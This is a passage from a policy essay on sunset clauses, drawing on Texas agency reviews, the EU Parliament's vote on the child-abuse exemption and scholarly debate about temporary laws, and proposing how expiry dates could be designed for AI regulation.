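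The procedure in July had the opposite default from a sunset clause. Parliament was at its second reading, when rejecting or amending the governments' text takes an absolute majority of 360 members (European Parliament, *Combating child sexual abuse*, 2026), so every member who stayed away helped the exemption return. Still, because of the lapse, encrypted services are now outside the exemption, which years of negotiation had not achieved.

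### Texas and its scheduled reviews

Texas has the most systematic experience with sunsets. Since 1977 most of its state agencies have come up for renewal, usually every 12 years. Before an agency's expiry date, the staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission study it, and the commission holds public hearings and recommends changes. The commission has five senators, five representatives and two members of the public. If the legislature does not pass a renewal bill, the agency closes after a year.

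By the commission's count, the legislature has abolished about 95 agencies, a little over 40 outright and the rest by moving their work elsewhere. The commission reviews some 20 to 30 agencies in each two-year cycle, so it has probably completed more than 500 reviews. Fewer than one in ten of those reviews ended in outright abolition, which is close to the 90% renewal rate in the example above. Many of the abolished bodies were small boards with few defenders. The reviews have had a larger effect on the agencies that survived, since their renewal bills usually include many of the changes the commission proposed.

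Texas's process can also break down. In 2017 Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick held back a bill to renew five agencies, including the Texas Medical Board, to force a special session on a bill restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. In that session the legislature renewed the agencies, but the bathroom bill failed. In 2019 the legislature did not renew the plumbing board, and Governor Greg Abbott kept it open using emergency powers still in effect after a hurricane. Other states found the reviews expensive. About three dozen adopted sunset laws between 1976 and 1981, and by 1990 roughly a dozen had repealed or suspended them.

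### The dispute among scholars

Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) defends temporary laws as a way to deal with uncertainty. Legislators who know little about a new danger can act quickly, watch what happens and decide again with better information. The executive usually knows more than the legislature about how a power works in practice, and it has to share some of that knowledge to get a renewal. Gersen also observes that temporary laws are harder to keep, because supporters must win again, but easier to pass, because opponents accept a short trial more readily. For example, the sunset on Section 215 probably made the Patriot Act easier to accept.

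In *The Sun Also Rises*, a study of the US tax code, Rebecca Kysar (2006) argues that expiry dates help politicians and lobbyists. A company that depends on an expiring tax break has to hire lobbyists and give to campaigns every time the date approaches, which gives legislators a reason to keep the break temporary. Congress extended the US research tax credit, created in 1981, about sixteen times before making it permanent in 2015.

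Economists reply that a company should pay less for a favor that lasts two years than for one that lasts twenty, so total spending need not rise. This is persuasive if legislators might let the favor expire. When everyone expects renewal, as they did with the research credit, the company in effect pays repeatedly for the same favor.

For AI, the disagreement partly depends on what expires. Developers would lobby to keep a liability shield or a ban on state laws, but many would lobby to end a testing requirement. A developer that wants weaker rules would have to get a permanent law repealed, but if the law has a sunset, the developer only needs to stall the renewal in one house or persuade one committee chair. Sunsets therefore protect well against a president who abuses a power but poorly against corrosive capture.

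### Which AI rules expire

Few AI laws and rules have sunset clauses. California's SB 53 has no end date, and the three bills before Congress in December 2026 do not seem to have one either. China's "interim" chatbot rules also have no expiry date. The US budget office can extend its own two-year rules on "unbiased" AI, so the body that holds the power also decides whether to keep it. The clearest sunset was the three-year limit on the Great American AI Act's suspension of state AI laws.

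Under the EU AI Act, the Commission must consider each year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. It must also evaluate the whole Act every few years, but the Act stays in force whatever the evaluation finds. The Commission's power to amend parts of the Act, including the list of high-risk uses, lasts for five years from August 2024. Unlike a power with an ordinary sunset clause, it then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the national governments object.

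A legislature that wants a real sunset can choose what expires.

| What expires | A precedent | What it would stop at the Model Safety Office | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole law | Section 702 | A hostile director keeping the licensing power for decades | Companies can end all oversight by blocking one vote |
| Emergency orders | Crisis measures under the EU's Digital Services Act, at most three months at a time | A suspension of Larch that drags on without a hearing | Officials can reissue the order under a new name |
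| Each added risk category | None in the AI laws described here | An official adding "social stability" to biological weapons | Legislators may approve categories in batches |

How well an expiry date limits emergency orders depends on who can renew them. Under the US National Emergencies Act, a president's emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have extended the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. A judge or the legislature should therefore decide whether to renew an order, and the law should forbid a new order based on the same facts.

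Making each added category expire addresses mission creep most directly. A regulator that discovers a new danger, such as models that copy themselves to other computers, could add it at once, and the category would lapse after perhaps 18 months unless the legislature voted it into law. No legislature held such a vote on the widening of the terrorist hash database. The original power also stays in place if legislators do nothing, so a developer cannot escape the rules on biological weapons by stalling a bill.

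### If the danger grows as the power lapses

AI models may be far more dangerous when a law expires than when it passed, and a legislature that takes months to agree on an extension could leave a country unprotected in the meantime. Europe's experience in 2020 and 2021 shows that such a gap can quickly have large effects.

Short gaps in a blocking power do less harm than long ones. If the power lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point a year, a gap as long as the 2025 government shutdown would raise that chance by about 0.12 of a point, and a four-year gap would raise it by four points. This understates the harm of a short gap, because a developer that knows the expiry date can wait and release a risky model the day after.

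A law can keep most of the benefit of a deadline without ending protection suddenly. Orders already in force could continue for a limited period, as under section 702, so that a model blocked for good reason does not immediately return to the market. Duties to test models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers are harder to abuse, so they could be permanent. If the legislature does not renew the blocking power, it could revert to a narrower version that requires a court's approval, much as section 215 went back to its older text.

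The legislature could also guarantee a separate vote on renewal, with no unrelated amendments. Congress has used similar fast-track rules for trade agreements. These rules would have stopped Paul from holding up the cyber-sharing law and House leaders from adding a currency ban to the section 702 renewal. At least six months before the vote, an independent office should publish a review of how officials used the power, including any cases like Larch's. The sunset date should fall well away from elections and from 30 September, when US government funding runs out.
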